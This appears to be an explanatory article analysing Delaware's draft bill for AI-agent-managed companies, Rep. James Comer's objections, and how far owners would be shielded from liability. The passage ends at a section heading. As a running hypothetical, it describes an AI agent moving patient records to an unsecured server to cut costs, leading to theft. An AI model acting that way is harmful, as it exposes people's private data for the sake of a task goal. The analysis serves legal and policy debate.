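# James Comer's liability and competition objections to Delaware's proposed AI-run companies

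## Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents

Delaware officials have proposed adding a new type of business entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), to state law. A single owner would fund the company, and an AI agent would run its daily business. The first AICs would enter a regulatory sandbox, a temporary, supervised program in which a state may exempt firms from specified rules while it monitors them. So far the plan exists only as a draft bill dated June 2, 2026. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan, as TechSpot reported in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

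### Companies, owners and Delaware

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners. It can hold property, sign contracts, borrow money, sue, and be sued in its own name. Suppose a bakery organized as a company owes its flour supplier $50,000, and its only asset is $20,000 in the bank. The supplier can take the $20,000 but generally cannot take the baker's house to cover the rest, because owning a company does not by itself make someone responsible for its debts. This rule, called limited liability, lets people back a risky venture without staking everything they own, but anyone the company cannot pay bears the loss. Owners are still liable for fraud they personally commit, and courts sometimes make them pay the company's debts when they have abused the company form.

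John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a Wilmington corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the AIC is "like any limited liability company" in that people form one to avoid being automatically liable for what the business owes.

An American business can register in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law then governs relations between the company and its owners. At the end of 2025, Delaware had 2,287,728 registered entities, more than twice its population, according to the state Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. About 72% were limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible form that most small and many large ventures use. Over two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are also registered in Delaware. The division attributes the state's popularity to its company statutes and specialist lawyers, the division's own quick filing service,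 and the Court of Chancery, a centuries-old business court that has written most of modern American corporate case law.

Taxes and fees from the division's work brought Delaware about $2.05 billion in fiscal 2025, and according to Spotlight Delaware, companies contribute about a third of all state revenue. Delaware therefore has a financial interest in offering the next popular kind of company, at a time when Elon Musk and others have been attacking its reputation as a place to incorporate. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, whose department registers companies, told the state's AI Commission in June 2026 that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues." Under the draft, each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000.

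### What an AI agent does: the case of Andon Market

An AI agent is software that makes decisions and acts toward set goals without routine human supervision, whereas a chatbot answers questions. For example, an agent given the job of restocking a shop compares suppliers, places the order and pays. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that the agent is the "doer."

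Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is run by an AI agent with help from human staff. The startup Andon Labs set it up as an experiment. The owners gave the agent, named Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with vendors, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Early on, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also muddled staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. The surplus included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

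In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. News outlets ran headlines saying that an AI had fired a human.

Software is not a legal person, so the AI agent Luna cannot employ anyone. The two workers it hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs is an ordinary company and supplies the legal capacity that Luna lacks. Under Delaware's proposal, a company would still supply that capacity, but the law would recognize the agent as the company's manager.

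### From a resolution to a draft bill

The proposal began with House Joint Resolution 7, which passed the state House with 40 votes on June 26, 2025 and the Senate with all 21 votes four days later, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). Governor Meyer signed it on July 23. The resolution directed the Delaware AI Commission, an advisory body the legislature had set up the year before, to work with the secretary of state on a framework for testing "agentic" AI, meaning AI that acts as an agent, but it did not create the sandbox itself. According to the governor's announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the sandbox would need legislation, with a draft due in January 2026.

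Two days after the signing, the commission approved the plan and picked corporate governance as the first field to explore. Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that an agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's existing rules. She said officials had far more questions than answers about whether the state should allow it, as Government Technology reported in *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

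The drafting ran late. In December 2025, a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, was still waiting to turn ideas from a working group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed into legislative text, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The 36-page draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated five months after the January target, and no member has sponsored it yet.

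On July 14, 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez promoted the plan in Fortune magazine with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. Their article, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, invited firms that build AI agents to help develop the framework.

The bill was still a draft that had not been introduced on November 19, 2026, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had said in June that the General Assembly, Delaware's legislature, would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, the state constitution requires three-fifths of the members elected to each chamber to approve it, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

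### The design in outline

The draft's two main parts set up the sandbox and define the company. An AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, which could not be another AIC. The company chapter allows the member to be a human being or an ordinary Delaware business entity, but only entities could apply under the sandbox chapter. As long as the sandbox is the only way to form an AIC, every AIC would belong to a Delaware company or similar body.

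The member forms the company by filing a public certificate that gives the company's name, the member's name and a statement of purpose describing in reasonable detail the business the AIC may conduct. Under the draft, an agent could therefore run an AIC but not start one, which answers the question Patibanda-Sanchez raised in 2025. The member then designates an AI agent as manager. A private operating agreement must summarize the agent's design, capabilities and training. If the company loses its manager, the member must run the business personally and designate another agent within 30 days.

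An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking, within the limits of its statement of purpose. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When the reporter asked whether that included a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it did but said he did not believe a company would try it. In practice, the officials who decide on admission would set the limit.

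The company could also sue and be sued in its own name, but under the draft only its member, the owner, may start a suit to enforce the company's rights. An agent could order candles, for example, but only the owner could decide to sue if they never came. Supporters have described the agent's role as slightly larger than this. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC would sue and be sued "at the agent's direction," and Zeberkiewicz has spoken of agents filing lawsuits.

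A Sandbox Committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The secretary of state would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission would also have seats. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the secretary of state would choose the last two voting members. Four legislators would be nonvoting members. An applicant would have to describe what it wants to test and the risks to outsiders, list the state rules it wants to be exempt from, prove that the company will have enough capital, and show that it can switch the agent off. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide but could extend the deadline.

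A participant in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty," which the proposal defines as an entity, a term that expressly excludes individuals. Read literally, the rule would let an AIC in the sandbox sell to companies but not to walk-in shoppers, so it could not run a store like Andon Market.

### Three time limits

Under the draft, a participant must finish its test within 24 months of the day the state issues its registration number. The state must put the sandbox into operation within six months of enactment, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it begins operating. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it.

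For example, if Meyer signed the bill on July 1, 2027 and the state took its full six months to prepare, the sandbox would open on January 1, 2028 and close on July 1, 2030, the day the act expired. Only a company that registered in the first six months could count on a full 24-month test; one that registered in January 2029 would have at most 18 months. If the state instead opened the sandbox on the day of signing, the program would close at the start of 2030, six months before the act expired.

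Legislators might have to vote on extending the act before they see the sandbox's findings, though the sandbox's main purpose is to inform them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise that the 30-month limit will leave the legislature "a full record" on which to decide what comes next. But the committee has up to six months after the last test period ends to deliver its final report. On the slower schedule, that deadline is January 1, 2031, half a year after the act expires. Even on the faster one, it could fall on the expiry date. The committee may publish interim reports, but the draft doesn't require them.

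Patibanda-Sanchez has said that if the tests go well, she wants to make the AIC permanent by moving it from the sandbox into Delaware's ordinary law.

### Why supporters want a legal identity for agents

Supporters reason that AI agents are already doing business and are hard to identify legally. At the June 2026 meeting, Callahan said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. When such a transaction goes wrong, he argued, no party is clearly accountable, and the people on the other side are left to deal with the problem.

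Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez propose to "wrap AI in legal form." They argue that giving an agent's activity its own company makes the agent's conduct visible and traceable, and gives a person with a claim a defined target for damages. To that end, the draft would require the public certificate to name the owner. Each AIC would need a registered agent, a person or firm (not an AI agent) with a staffed office in Delaware that accepts legal papers for the company. The AI manager would have to document every action it takes in a signed record. Before doing business with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who is behind the test, when it ends and where to complain.

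They also warn that if the United States gives autonomous businesses no lawful place to operate, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They note that the modern corporation was also contested when it was new.

The argument is stronger for some agents than for others. A vendor with a grievance against Andon Market can already sue Andon Labs, without a new kind of entity. Callahan's worry has more force when nobody can tell whose software made the trade. But the sandbox is voluntary, and an operator who likes being anonymous has little reason to apply for a registration number unless the plan offers something in return. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive would be the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield.

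## What Comer's letter alleged and demanded

Comer argued that the AIC could let powerful bad actors escape liability for what their companies do, and that it could protect wealthy AI investors while locking out their competitors. He asked Meyer, a Democrat, for documents and answers by November 9, two weeks after the letter was dated.

He announced the inquiry the same day in a news release, which Targeted News Service carried under a headline beginning "Comer Investigates Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency." No AIC exists, so the case for expecting harm has to rest on the wording of the draft and on how AI agents behave elsewhere. The complaint about transparency concerns what Delaware officials have already done, and the state's files could confirm or refute it.

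### The liability argument

Comer's concern, as TechSpot reported it, is that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI agent, not a person, makes the company's business decisions.
2. Some of those decisions will harm other people.
3. Nobody can collect damages from the agent, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing.
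4. The owner generally does not owe what the company owes.
5. The company may have too little money to pay for the harm.
6. Therefore some people will suffer harm and nobody will compensate them.

Suppose an AIC sells scheduling software to clinics. To save money, its agent moves patient records to an unsecured server, and thieves copy them. The patients never dealt with the AIC, but they can sue it. If their losses total $2 million and the company has $100,000, they bear most of the loss unless a court makes someone else pay.

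Much of this could happen with an ordinary LLC, which can also run out of money. But limited liability does not generally excuse people from paying for harm they personally cause, so if a careless human had managed the company, the patients could sue that person as well. With an AI manager, they have no such person to sue. This may make little difference to how much the patients recover, since few managers have $2 million to spare, but a person who might have to pay also has a reason to be careful.

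This gap may already exist under current law, without the AIC. In a 2023 Science essay, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite at the start of their Fortune article, Nay and his co-authors found no clear legal bar in several states to a business that software runs on its own. If they are right, a business owner can already put an AI agent in charge of an LLC and keep the usual liability protection. Comer would then need to show that the AIC gives owners more protection than such an LLC does, or that official approval would make the arrangement much more common.

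Comer's charge about bad actors depends on an owner being able to profit from wrongdoing and still keep the liability shield. TechSpot reported that the draft has exceptions for fraud, willful lawbreaking, and allowing activities that the owner knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. A bad actor would therefore have to benefit from the harm without doing any of these things, or at least without leaving proof. An owner might try to do this by choosing an aggressive agent, giving it a lawful goal, and avoiding learning how it meets that goal.

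Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, objected more mildly. According to TechSpot, he told the Financial Times that the liability shield appeared too generous and the case for it underdeveloped. Someone could agree with Baker and still doubt that many wrongdoers would volunteer for a program that monitors them.

### The competition argument

Comer's other charge starts with the people who helped to shape the plan:

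1. AI companies took part in designing the program.
2. They used their position to obtain rules that favor them.
3. Those rules give participants valuable advantages, such as exemptions from state regulations.
4. Rival companies cannot get the same advantages on equal terms.
5. Therefore the program protects investors in the favored companies from competition.

Norm Ai's role supports the claim that industry took part. There is also good evidence that participants would benefit. Spotlight Delaware described the bill as a way to temporarily ease state regulations on companies deploying AI.

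The other steps are harder to establish. Officials who want workable rules for AI agents have an ordinary reason to consult people who build them, so Norm Ai's participation does not show that it obtained favors. To show that, Comer would need evidence that a company asked for a particular provision, got it, and stood to gain more from it than its rivals. The claim that rivals would be locked out is partly a prediction about whom the Sandbox Committee will admit, since it has not yet admitted or rejected anyone.

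"Protecting investors" can also mean protecting them from creditors and people with legal claims, as limited liability does, or from competitors, as barriers to entry do. If Delaware admitted every qualified applicant, investors would keep their limited liability but largely lose their protection from competitors. More companies would then have shielded owners, which is the concern behind Comer's liability charge. Admitting only a few companies would limit the possible harm but give those few a bigger head start. Delaware therefore cannot answer both objections just by changing how many companies it admits.

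### What the requested records could show

TechSpot reported that Comer asked for details of safety assessments and industry involvement. The safety request relates mainly to the liability charge. An assessment might describe how often agents make costly mistakes, whether a person can stop them in time, or how much money a company should hold to cover the damage. If officials had such estimates and wrote a weaker safeguard than they justified, that would strongly support Comer's charge. Delaware would have a better case if a careful study was behind the draft's capital requirement.

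If the state has no assessments, officials may have written a liability shield without first studying the risks. The assessments may also be missing because the draft leaves each applicant to describe the risks of its own test, and no one can apply yet. Either way, their absence would reflect poorly on the state's preparation, but it would not show that an AIC would hurt anyone.

The request about industry bears on the competition charge. Patibanda-Sanchez's working group explored possible structures for the sandbox before the subcommittee turned its ideas into a bill, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission. A company would have had its best opportunity to influence the basic design while the group was still choosing a structure. Membership lists, early drafts and comments from that period would be better evidence of any such influence than correspondence about the finished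 text.

Such records could show, for example, that a company proposed an admission rule that only it could easily meet, or instead that officials rejected what companies asked for or that several competitors wanted the same thing. They would also help settle the complaint about transparency, because anyone could compare what the state told the public about industry's role with what companies did.

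The same records could be relevant to the liability charge if they showed who asked for the owner's protection and why. A memo explaining why ordinary LLC protection would not be enough, or why officials chose these exceptions and not broader ones, would partly answer Baker's complaint that the shield lacked a developed justification.

### The warning of federal legislation

Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. Depending on its wording, such a law could cover only companies with AI managers, or it could extend beyond the AIC to state AI programs that have nothing to do with limited liability.

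Comer issued the warning late in his time as chair. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will gain control of Congress and its subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is to take over the Oversight Committee. On November 18, Garcia released letters warning 13 allies of President Trump to save their records for upcoming investigations (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

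Comer had about ten weeks between sending his letter demanding documents and losing the chair. Garcia could continue the Delaware inquiry or drop it. Comer could still propose a bill from the minority, but would need Democratic votes to pass it. Delaware's legislators do not expect to take up the AIC until 2027, so they may debate the draft after Comer has lost control of the investigation.

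## How far the owner would be shielded from liability

The draft gives an AIC's owner the same basic protection as the owner of an ordinary Delaware LLC. It also adds a clause that the LLC rule lacks, and in return requires the owner to keep the company adequately capitalized. Whether an owner would be safer with an AIC than with an LLC therefore depends on why someone is suing.

Take the clinic example again, in which thieves copied patient records that an AIC's agent had moved to an unsecured server. The company cannot cover the losses, so the patients decide to sue its owner, a Delaware corporation. They could argue that:

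- the owner owes the money because it owns the company;
- the owner is responsible for what the agent did, even if the owner did nothing wrong; or
- the owner was itself careless, for example in choosing an agent with a history of mishandling data.

Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrongful act. For example, a delivery company usually has to pay when its driver negligently hits a pedestrian on the job, even if it hired and trained the driver carefully.

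### Owning the company

Under section 81-303(a) of the Delaware House of Representatives draft, only the AIC is responsible for its debts. The member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member," even after the company dissolves. Patients who sued the owner would lose if their only argument was that the owner owns the company.

The word "solely" limits the protection to liability that comes from owning the AIC. An owner can still be liable for other reasons. For example, an owner that signed a personal guarantee for the AIC's office lease would owe the rent because it promised to pay.

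Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023) protects the members of ordinary LLCs from the company's debts in very similar words to the AIC draft, whether the debts arise from a contract or a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence). It also protects an LLC's managers. The AIC draft has no matching protection for its manager, which is software and owns nothing. If an AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the business until it designates a new one. A court might then have to decide whether the member is still "acting as a member." It probably is, since the draft requires the member to step in.

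The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a blog post on what the plan means for directors' and officers' insurance, says the AIC gives owners the same kind of limited liability as a more traditional company, which is a fair description of clause (a).

Clause (b) concerns formalities, the routines that keep a company's affairs separate from its owner's. Under the draft, neglecting them is not "by itself" a reason to make the member pay. An AIC has more of these routines than most small companies, because the agent and the member must each keep a signed record of every action they take. If the clinic company's log had gaps, the patients could not collect from the owner for that reason alone, but they could use the gaps alongside other evidence.

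Under § 81-303, the owner's shield depends on the AIC being adequately capitalized, but not on it logging the agent's activity or making the required disclosures to counterparties. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, wrote that all three are conditions. An AIC that broke the logging or disclosure rules could lose its place in the sandbox, but its owner would not automatically owe its debts. The owner would be at risk if the breach amounted to a willful violation of law, which is one of the draft's exceptions to the shield.

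### Answering for the agent

Clause (c) is the part with no counterpart in the LLC rule. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act that caused the harm, the member is not liable for the act under agency law, or "solely" because the company was the member's "instrumentality," or tool. Adequately capitalized means roughly that the company had enough assets and cash for its business and debts.

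Agency law covers relationships in which one party acts on another's behalf and under its control. In an ordinary company, an employee is the company's agent, not the owner's, so the company is vicariously liable for the employee's mistakes and the owner usually isn't. To hold the owner liable under agency law, someone would have to show that the company itself was acting as the owner's agent, which is difficult when the company's managers make their own decisions.

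The owner's control might be easier to prove with an AIC. The company has one owner, who picks the agent and may change the agent's abilities and training. By definition, the agent pursues "specific, predetermined goals." Patients whose records the AIC moved could argue that the owner therefore controlled the company and that it moved the records on the owner's behalf. Clause (c) of the draft would defeat this argument if the company had enough capital at the time. The draft also makes the AI manager an agent of the AIC, so the company is responsible for the manager's acts.

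Outside the AIC, the law on liability for AI agents is unsettled. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats agency law as a sound framework for dealing with the risks of AI agents, but American courts have not squarely addressed how it applies to them, according to the law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026). Since software cannot pay part of the damages as a human agent could, Venable expects that courts may rely more on negligence and product liability than on dividing responsibility between an agent and its principal, the party the agent acts for. Delaware would settle part of this question by statute, in favor of owners, before the courts have had much chance to consider it.

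The word "instrumentality" comes from a different area of law, veil piercing, in which a court disregards the separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021), Delaware's Court of Chancery listed the factors it considers, including whether the company had adequate capital, could pay its debts and observed formalities, whether its dominant owner siphoned off its money, and whether it was just a facade for that owner. No single factor is decisive, and the court must also find fraud or some other injustice in how the owner used the company.

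Courts developed those tests for corporations, and how well they suit LLCs is debated. The law firm MG+M argues in *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* that LLCs need a different veil-piercing analysis. An AIC would differ even more from the companies judges had in mind, since its owner is supposed to leave the daily business to software.

Clause (c) could change veil piercing a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose the owner treats the AIC's bank account as its own, moving money in and out, but always leaves enough to pass the capital test. In an ordinary case, a judge could weigh this behavior with everything else. The owner of an AIC would argue that the capital test settles the issue, citing clause (d), under which fraud, willful lawbreaking or business outside the stated purpose makes a member liable "even if" the company is adequately capitalized. If those are the only exceptions,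 a court could no longer pierce the veil for other kinds of injustice.

There is a good argument that clause (c) would not block ordinary veil-piercing claims. Delaware courts already require injustice, as well as proof that the company was its owner's instrument, before they pierce the veil. A claim based on both is not "solely" about instrumentality. The draft also keeps general principles of law and equity in force wherever they are consistent with the act. On this reading, the clause mostly restates existing veil-piercing law and mainly adds protection against agency claims. This reading fits the word "solely" better, but it leaves the capital condition with very little effect in veil-piercing cases, and courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make a statutory condition meaningless.

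The timing could also cause disputes. Suppose the agent moved the records in March, when the AIC had plenty of cash, and the thieves struck in June, when it was nearly broke. The owner is protected if the relevant act is the move, but may not be if it is the failure to secure the server, which continued into June. The agent's log would help establish the dates, but someone would also need to work out the company's finances on each date, and the draft does not specify which side has to prove that the capital was adequate.

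If an AIC fails the capital test, its owner loses the protection of clause (c), and a court would then apply ordinary agency and veil-piercing law. The owner does not automatically owe the AIC's debts, and clause (a) would still protect the owner from claims based on ownership alone. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list a failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the shield, which makes the consequence sound more direct.

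They may be right in practice, because the shield comes with a duty for members to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. Ordinary Delaware law also lets creditors enforce an LLC member's obligation to contribute capital. In a case described in an opinion from Delaware Courts, a co-founder never made a contribution that the LLC agreement required, and a friend who had lent the company money sued to enforce it. But an LLC's owners can usually decide how much to promise, while an AIC's owner would owe whatever the capital test requires. If courts enforced the duty literally after a large loss, the owner could lose much of what the shield was meant to protect.

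### The owner's own carelessness

The patients' best argument may be that the owner itself did something wrong. Section 81-302(c) appears to leave this open, because being a member does not block claims under other law, such as negligence law, against "the person or the AIC because of the person's conduct." The owner's conduct includes choosing an agent, training it and putting it in charge of medical records.

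D.C. Code's *No agency power of member as member* has a provision for LLCs in Washington that is nearly identical to the Delaware draft's, but it preserves liability only for the company. A note in the D.C. Code traces that language to a 2006 uniform LLC act, a model for states to copy. The Delaware draft adds "the person." If its drafters started from the uniform text, they deliberately confirmed that owners remain answerable for their own conduct.

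Section 8003(d), in the bill's sandbox provisions, supports the same conclusion. A sandbox participant, which is also the AIC's owner, "is not immune from civil damages for acts or omissions under this chapter." The participant must also obey the state's criminal and consumer protection laws. Section 8003(d) comes directly after the provision that lets the committee excuse participants from regulations, and is most naturally read as clarifying that a participant excused from a licensing rule must still pay for harm it causes.

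The patients might also use § 8003(d) to argue that the sandbox chapter's rule against immunity cancels the owner's liability shield altogether. The shield is in the company chapter, which the draft makes "subject in all respects" to the sandbox chapter. This argument would probably fail, because the sandbox chapter also requires each AIC to tell its counterparties that the owner has the company chapter's liability shields. That warning would make no sense if the shields did not exist. Even without a shield, the patients would need some rule that makes the owner pay, such as the law of negligence.

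The required warning also describes the shields as applying "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation." The patients never had a transaction with the AIC, so they could argue that the shield protects the owner only against the clinics that bought the software. The shield clauses contain no such restriction, so the owner probably has the stronger argument. Still, the two chapters don't match, and whether the shield applies to claims by people who never dealt with the company is too important to leave unclear.

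The owner might also be able to use clause (c) against a negligence claim. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes principals liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. An owner could therefore argue that the patients' claim is an agency claim, and that clause (c) bars it if the AIC had enough capital.

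This argument is weak but not absurd. Clause (c) protects the member from liability for the AIC's actions, but the patients would be suing over the owner's own conduct. Section 81-302(c) also preserves liability for that conduct without mentioning capital. A court reading the two provisions together should allow the claim. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding one sentence stating that nothing in § 81-303 limits a member's liability for its own negligence.

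Even with the claim available, the patients could lose. They would have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their losses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that courts might examine how a business selected its AI vendor, whether it tested the agent before deployment, how it monitored the agent's outputs and kept humans involved, and how it responded to incidents. The law firm expects the standard of care to change quickly, so deploying a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight might look reasonable now and negligent later.

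The patients would have a strong case if the owner's tests had shown that the agent moved files to cheap, unsecured storage whenever it had to cut costs, and the owner put it in charge anyway. The sandbox application might also help them, because applicants must describe the risks to the public and how they will protect data. An owner who had listed data theft as a risk could hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

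The owner might reply that the law defines an AI agent as software that works without routine human supervision, so the legislature cannot have expected the owner to watch every decision. That is partly reasonable, because the draft allows an owner to leave daily decisions to the agent. But the draft also calls for applicants to have a plan for monitoring the test, and it doesn't excuse ignoring a warning.

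Suppose instead that the owner chose a well-regarded agent, tested it for months and checked on it regularly, and it still did something nobody had seen before. The owner may not have been negligent. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy can produce outcomes that neither its developers nor the people deploying it can fully anticipate. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm to others.

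Vicarious liability would fill that gap because it does not depend on the owner being careless. But clause (c) removes vicarious liability when the AIC has enough capital. If the owner had been careful, patients could then probably sue only the company.

The draft also affects who pays for the lawsuit. An AIC must indemnify (reimburse) its member for costs that the member incurs because it is the member. The main exceptions are claims arising from improper payouts and from the member's breach of its duties of loyalty and care to the company. If the owner spent $80,000 successfully defending itself against the patients, the company might owe it that money from the $100,000 that the patients were hoping to share. If the owner lost because it had deployed the agent carelessly, it would probably also have breached its duty of care to the AIC, in which case it would have to bear the cost itself.

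### What existing LLC law may already allow

Software might already be able to run an LLC, so an LLC run by a person may be the wrong comparison for the AIC. According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2021), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC.

Bayern's method relies on the freedom LLC law gives owners to arrange their company as they like. A founder forms an LLC, writes an agreement that commits it to following a program's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving the company with assets and instructions but no members. The LLC is a legal person and follows the program's decisions, though the program itself is still not a legal person.

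Delaware is an obvious place to try AI-run companies because its LLC law declares a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract (Bayern 2021, *Business Law Beyond Business*). Bayern added that he does not oppose mandatory rules for how companies govern themselves. Nay's 2023 *Science* essay found that several states have no clear bar to a company with no human in charge.

If Bayern and Nay are right, the AIC would in some ways protect the public better than the companies the law already permits. The clearest difference is that an AIC would always have a named owner whose conduct a court could examine, because it dissolves if it has no member and its operating agreement cannot change that rule. Bayern's ownerless LLC could leave the patients with nobody to investigate except a founder who withdrew years ago. An ordinary LLC also has no statutory duty to top up its capital, log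 its agent's actions or warn its customers that software is in charge.

However, a court might not accept Bayern's LLC, even if no law clearly prohibits it. The court might decide that the company had dissolved when its last member left, or that the person who set up the program was really running the business. Patibanda-Sanchez herself thought that an agent probably could not start an LLC under Delaware's current rules. Rather than rely on existing law, the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager.

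Several other states recognize businesses governed through blockchain-based software, which runs on a shared digital ledger, but Delaware's plan stands out for expressly allowing AI agents to be managers, as Quinn reported. An owner who chose an AIC over an ordinary LLC would get clause (c) and a more certain legal status for its agent.

A wrongdoer who wants to blame software can already form an LLC without asking a committee for admission or proving that the company has enough money, which weakens one part of Comer's argument. But the LLC's owner would still face agency law and the full range of veil-piercing factors, while the owner of a well-funded AIC could cite a statute in their defense, which strengthens another part.

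### Too generous or too weak

Law professor Andrew Baker finds the shield too generous. Ann Lipton, also a law professor, questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would actually give its owners the intended protection, according to *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026). John Jenkins, who writes about corporate law, said his own concern was more fundamental. He asked why anyone would want an entity designed to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

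Baker's criticism fits clause (c) best. A careful owner with a well-funded AIC would escape vicarious liability even when the agent was acting for the owner's benefit and within the owner's control. Defenders need to explain why that owner should be better protected than someone who runs the same software through an ordinary LLC. According to TechSpot, critics also doubt that the exceptions are enough when software makes the decisions and people collect the profits.

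The draft also supports Lipton's doubt. Section 81-302(c) leaves careless owners open to negligence claims, and the duty to add capital could make even careful owners pay. How courts in other states would rule is also uncertain. Under the draft, Delaware law governs a member's liability for an AIC's debts, and companies that deal with an AIC in the sandbox must bring their disputes to the Court of Chancery. The clinic's patients made no such deal, so if they lived in California they might sue there. The Innovation Attorney raises the question of whether a court in another state would respect the shield when the victim lives in that state. Judges there might accept Delaware's rule on the company's debts and still apply California negligence law to the owner's conduct.

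So the shield could be too generous to some owners and unreliable for others. A careful owner who keeps enough money in the company benefits most, unless the duty to add capital cancels out the benefit. Owners who ignore warnings get much less protection. This makes sense if the aim is to reward care, but it does little for the patients, who lose the same amount whether or not the owner was careful.

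The plan's defenders reply that the shield comes with obligations and operates only inside the sandbox. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the arrangement as "capital tied to liability" and stress that criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full. They also promise injured people a defined target, which is useful when several agents are involved. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that whoever the law decides to blame, someone first has to work out which AI did what. A company with one named owner and a signed log would make that easier. But this doesn't explain why the owner needs protection from vicarious liability, since the log would be just as useful without that protection.

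Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC to any LLC when he spoke to Spotlight Delaware, and the comparison is accurate for clause (a). If the AIC protected owners no more than an LLC does, Delaware could delete clause (c) and leave vicarious liability and veil piercing to the courts, as it does for LLCs. The best reason to keep the clause is that nobody yet knows how courts will apply agency law to AI agents, and few companies may volunteer for a test if an adverse ruling could make them responsible for everything their agent does. But that argument supports temporary protection for participants in an experiment. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC permanent, and the legislature would then need a better reason than uncertainty to give its owners more protection than other companies' owners have.

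## Whether a wrongdoer could hide behind the company

An owner who deliberately uses an AIC to cheat people or break the law loses the liability shield, no matter how much money the company has. Comer's objection about bad actors is more persuasive when the agent breaks the law without being told to, or when the people who profit are hidden behind the company that owns the AIC.

### The exceptions to the shield

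Section 81-303(d) of the Delaware House of Representatives draft contains two exceptions under which the member is liable. The first applies if the member "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of ..." The second applies if the member "caused or allowed" the AIC to do business that it knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose.

The choice of verbs could decide cases, because an owner can allow something just by failing to stop it, while "using" a company to break the law suggests that the owner meant to. The drafters wrote "allowed" only in the purpose exception, and a court would probably assume the difference was deliberate.

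The draft doesn't specify which of the company's debts the member is liable for. Suppose an AIC owes $30,000 to customers its member cheated and $500,000 to an honest lender. The member might owe only the $30,000 or the full $530,000. The smaller amount seems more likely, because § 81-303(d) qualifies a clause about liability for particular acts, but the lender would have some basis for arguing that the member owes the full amount.

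### A wide definition of "willful"

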